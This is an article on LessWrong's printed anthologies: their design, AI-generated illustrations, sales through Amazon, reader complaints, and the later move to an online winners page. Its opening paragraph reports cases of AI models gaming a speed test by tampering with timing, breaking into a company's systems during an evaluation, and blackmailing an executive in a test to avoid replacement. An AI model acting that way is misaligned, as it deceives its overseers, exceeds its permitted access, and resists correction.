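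Later evidence supports some of these ideas better than others. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to make a program run faster, had tampered with the timing instead. Later, OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. Both cases look like Christiano's first route on a small scale. The break-in also fits the pattern Turner and Smith described, since the models gained access because it was useful for a task. The two cases are weaker evidence for mesa-optimizers, because a system can pursue a high score without having a lasting objective of its own, and OpenAI described the break-in as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. Tests that Anthropic published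 in 2025 come closer to showing self-preservation. Models from several companies, placed in a fictional firm that planned to replace them, sometimes blackmailed an executive to prevent it. But the researchers had built the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the results are better evidence of what models can do under pressure than of what goals their training gave them.

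## Design, printing, sales and the printed set that followed

Pace led the work on *The Engines of Cognition* for LessWrong, the design firm Asimov Collective put the books together, and Hemlock Printers in Canada printed them, according to *Book Launch*. The four-volume set cost $30 on Amazon, a dollar more than the pre-order price of the first set, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*. Each volume measures 5 by 7.75 inches (12.7 by 19.7 cm), and the pages are about 60% larger than those of the first set.

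Sources disagree about the page count. The book catalogue Margins, under *The Engines of Cognition*, lists 948 pages, while Gasarch gives 720. Gasarch gave the same number for the first set in *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*, so it was probably left over from that review. One buyer's list of misprints also supports the higher figure, because it mentions page 206 of *Incentives*, and four volumes of that length would total more than 800 pages.

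One buyer was sad to see the books get bigger, and another missed the tiny format of the first set, which they had found more elegant. But a reader with good eyesight had warned that some people would find the first set's print really hard to read. A member of the LessWrong team also found it hard to read, and was surprised that more buyers hadn't complained.

### Pictures that began as a river map

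Each essay has its own picture, which the team and Asimov Collective made with VQGAN+CLIP, an image-making program that anyone could run from public notebooks online. The program combines two neural networks, VQGAN, which generates images, and CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It starts from a base image and repeatedly makes small changes that raise the image's score against a written prompt, so the picture gradually comes to match what the prompt describes.

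According to LessWrong's page for the books, the base image was the cover of the previous set, which used a map of the Mississippi River. The prompt for *Trust* specified the set's title in the style of the illustrator Alex Hillkurtz, with a system of gears, watercolour, Greek architecture and a blue and white palette. It ended with "Trending on Artstation", a reference to a website where professional artists show their work. People often added that phrase because it tended to make the results look more polished.

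The prompt for each essay used the essay's title. The two teams generated about 60 images per essay, varying the wording slightly, and chose one. That comes to roughly 3,500 images for the whole set.

One reader noticed that the swirly pictures all had the same basic structure, wondered what was underneath, and scrolled down to find the river. The team liked the idea of a tradition in which each year's covers would develop from the previous year's.

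This was a cheap way to give 59 unrelated essays a common look, but the pictures are only loosely connected to the arguments. The program could draw something from a title like "Gears vs Behavior", but "In My Culture" gave it almost no information about the essay. The illustrations appeared only in print, so people who had read the essays online had a reason to buy the books.

### From 25 countries to one shop

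The first set was far more popular than the team expected. The team planned to print 500 sets and sold that many in 48 hours, according to an email in Marginal Revolution's *What is the meta-rational thing to do here?* (2020). *Final Day to Order LW Books by Christmas for US* reported that by the last day for guaranteed Christmas delivery in North America, the team had sold 1,600 sets and increased the print run by an order of magnitude. Sales passed 2,000 soon afterwards, and over 96% of customers had bought only one set.

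The team eventually printed 4,000 sets and sold nearly all of them within a year. It had tried to ship them to about 25 countries, each of which took a lot of setting up, but most bought very few copies. In December 2021, more than 300 sets were still in Australia. A team member admitted that they had decided in a hurry and hadn't really thought about how small Australia is. A commenter thought the order was defensible because the LessWrong group in Melbourne had 563 members on Facebook, but another replied that joining a Facebook group is an extremely weak commitment.

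For *The Engines of Cognition*, the team therefore left nearly everything to Amazon. The team stocked the American site first and promised copies on the British site within weeks. It would not ship to other regions itself. Anyone who wanted 20 or more sets could email Pace.

Buyers abroad soon found that Amazon was selling the set in some other countries without the team arranging it. Amazon automatically created a British listing that resold the American stock before the team had sent any books to Britain. A buyer in Germany calculated that a set from America would cost about $45 with shipping and taxes. Splitting a bulk order among friends would barely help, because a set weighs about 1.2 kg and German postage goes up above 1 kg. Then Amazon's German site listed the books for €36, and the buyer concluded that the team might never need to ship books to other regions by hand again.

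Amazon sent at least one buyer's set in a plastic bubble-wrap bag instead of a box, so the edges got dented. Another buyer's books arrived with the corners so badly bruised that the buyer expected to return them.

### Complaints about the books

The most thorough criticism in the comments on *Book Launch* came from a buyer who loved the design and had measured it with a ruler. The coloured bars that mark each chapter at the edge of the page varied in width from about 0.75 to 4.25 mm, which the buyer didn't mind. The buyer was irritated by the footers, which sometimes came within 2 mm of the edge. Pace's first reply, about extra pages, missed the point. On a second reading, Pace agreed that the designers could move the footer up by a millimetre or two without adding any pages, because there was already a gap of about 10 mm between the footer and the main text.

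The endnotes had worse problems. They were in a thin italic font that made authors, titles and dates hard to tell apart. Some dates were missing, two notes on one page had merged, and many entries lacked the details needed to find the text. The buyer could identify one source only by following the link in the original online essay. Poor endnotes matter more in these books than in most because the essays began as web pages full of links, which the endnotes had to replace. Pace said the team had been short of time for the endnotes and wished they had been better.

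Several people wanted an e-book or an audiobook. Pace said there would be only physical books for now, though that might change. Someone offered to compile the online posts into an e-book and asked how much of the value this would capture. The answer was perhaps 25%, because it would lack the art, layout and added material, though the number of downloads would at least be informative.

The few public ratings are good. On Margins, 30 readers gave the set an average of 4.33 out of 5, and 27 of them gave it four or five stars. People who finish and rate a four-volume collection of forum posts probably liked the forum already.

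Most later comments on the launch post came from people who couldn't buy the set. One couldn't find it anywhere, and others had missed it and asked for a reprint. The number of sets sold can't be worked out from these comments, because the launch post doesn't give the print run. The set may only have been temporarily out of stock, since Amazon limited how many books the team could keep there and restocking could take a week or two. By August 2023 both of the first two sets were on sale again. A commenter thanked the team for putting the first one back into print.

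### *The Carving of Reality*

One more printed set followed, although the team had not committed to another anthology when the 2020 Review opened in December 2021. It wanted to see how *The Engines of Cognition* sold, and was also considering a book of Yudkowsky's core essays or single-topic books drawn from the site's whole history.

At the same time, the team changed what it asked voters to judge. The earlier votes had officially been about what to put in a book, which made it awkward to reward work that was important but tedious, or far too long to print. Voters were now to judge a post's intellectual contribution, and the team would decide later what to do with the winners. It still ended up printing a third set of books.

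Arnold announced it on 16 August 2023 in *Book Launch: "The Carving of Reality"*. It has 43 essays by 29 authors, nearly all from 2020, and cost $30 like its predecessor. The gap between the vote and the books had grown by then:

| Set | Posts from | Results of the vote | Launch | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Map that Reflects the Territory* | 2018 | January 2020 | December 2020 | 10 |
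| *The Engines of Cognition* | 2019 | February 2021 | December 2021 | 11 |
| *The Carving of Reality* | 2020 | February 2022 | August 2023 | 18 |

The results of the following year's Review were already six months old when the third set came out.

Each of its four volumes has a pair of themes. Arnold got the idea from the essays on coordination, many of which also discussed what made it difficult. The top-ranked post of 2020, Catherine Olsson's announcement of microCOVID.org, is a good example. The site estimated an activity's COVID risk in microCOVIDs, each a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease.

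Before the microCOVID calculator existed, people who shared a house but disagreed about caution had to negotiate each visit to friends separately, and many gave up. The calculator gave each activity a risk number, so a household could agree on a risk budget and let everybody use it as they liked. Other houses set a tax instead, and people could do whatever they wanted if they paid their housemates a dollar per microCOVID. In the foreword to *Coordination & Constraint*, Arnold argues that the scarce resource had been the energy to negotiate, and that the calculator made negotiating take far less of it.

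Two volumes are largely about AI. *Alignment & Agency* has nine essays, including Evan Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. *Timelines & Takeoff* has seven, on when and how powerful technology might permanently change the world. Some of these approach AI indirectly, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's essay on Cortés and other conquerors as precedents for a takeover, and one argues that nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction. A newcomer interested in AI could start with these two books, whereas the 2019 set had no such starting point. *Reality & Reason* also contains several technical essays by alignment researchers, so the separation was incomplete.

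The team made the art with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The logo on the spine of *Coordination & Constraint* was printed out of line with those on the other books, which Arnold joked was proof that coordination is hard.

The team again set up a listing only in the United States. A commenter then pointed out that Amazon ran a programme for reselling sellers' stock abroad. The team's account already had it switched on, and the set was for sale in Britain and Germany. Arnold hadn't checked because a year of book administration had been exhausting.

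### Why the team turned to a web page

On 28 February 2024 the team announced a new section of the site for the winning essays in *New LessWrong review winner UI ("The LeastWrong" section and full-art post pages)*. Only a small fraction of the people who read the essays had seen the books. The books took a very long time to make, felt disconnected from the rest of the site, and needed constant attention to shipping, sales and new print runs. The team thought its effort would be better spent making the essays more memorable to read online.

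These are good reasons for a small organisation whose main product is a website. The first would be weak by itself, since the 2021 launch announcement had offered the books to people who read best away from screens and didn't check the site regularly, and the web page is of little use to them. A commenter on *Book Launch: "The Carving of Reality"* argued for paper because a moment's boredom on a screen is enough to make a reader open another tab. Someone else replied that digital text is much easier to highlight and copy into notes, and that a person who forgets an essay within months has gained little by reading it on paper. A third pointed out that people are more likely to read a handsome book that a friend gives them than a link to the same essays.

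The page displays the top 50 posts of each year in six online "books": *Rationality*, *Optimization*, *World*, *Practical*, *AI Strategy* and *Technical AI Safety*. Posts appear darkened until a logged-in user has read them. The 50-post limit is simpler than the printed sets' page limit, because a very long essay no longer pushes out shorter ones. Alexander's "1960" ranked tenth and so qualifies, though it was left out of *The Engines of Cognition*.

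The team also found a better way to connect the pictures with the essays. It gives each essay to the language model GPT-4 and asks for three visual metaphors. Midjourney turns these into about a dozen images, and a moderator picks one. For the 2019 books, the team gave the image program only each essay's title and a few words about style.

Readers mostly admired the art but found some titles hard to read against it. They argued more about the name, "The LeastWrong". Several disliked it because it suggested that these were the most accurate posts on the site. Voters had also cared about originality and importance, and the community didn't have enough people to check everything. The team renamed the page "Best of LessWrong" but kept the old name in its web address. The 2019 vote fits the objection, since Alexander's review of *The Secret Of Our Success* finished fourth despite a detailed and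 unanswered complaint about its facts.

The page can handle such complaints better than a book can. In the comments on *Are we full of bullshit?*, the December 2025 announcement of the 2024 Review, a LessWrong team member explained that if a critical review of a post gets at least 10 karma, the site displays it wherever it features that post's reviews. The team member's example was a leading essay on AI control, which means keeping AI systems safe to use even if they have bad intentions. People skimming the page also see John Wentworth's case against the essay.

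The announcement mentions no book. It describes the vote as a strong indicator of which posts should go into the online "Best of 2024", with some room for editorial judgement. The results came out in February 2026:

| Stage of the 2024 Review | Posts |
|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 671 |
| Received a review and a positive total of votes | 196 |
| For display online | 50 |

About 1% of the year's posts were printed. There were 363 voters, about four times as many as in the 2019 Review, but only 135 of them cast six or more votes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came first and wrote six of the top 50 posts.

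LessWrong still advertises the three printed sets, for 2018, 2019 and 2020, on its Best of LessWrong page. An index of posts about books on LessWrong has entries as late as August 2026, but no announcement of a fourth set.
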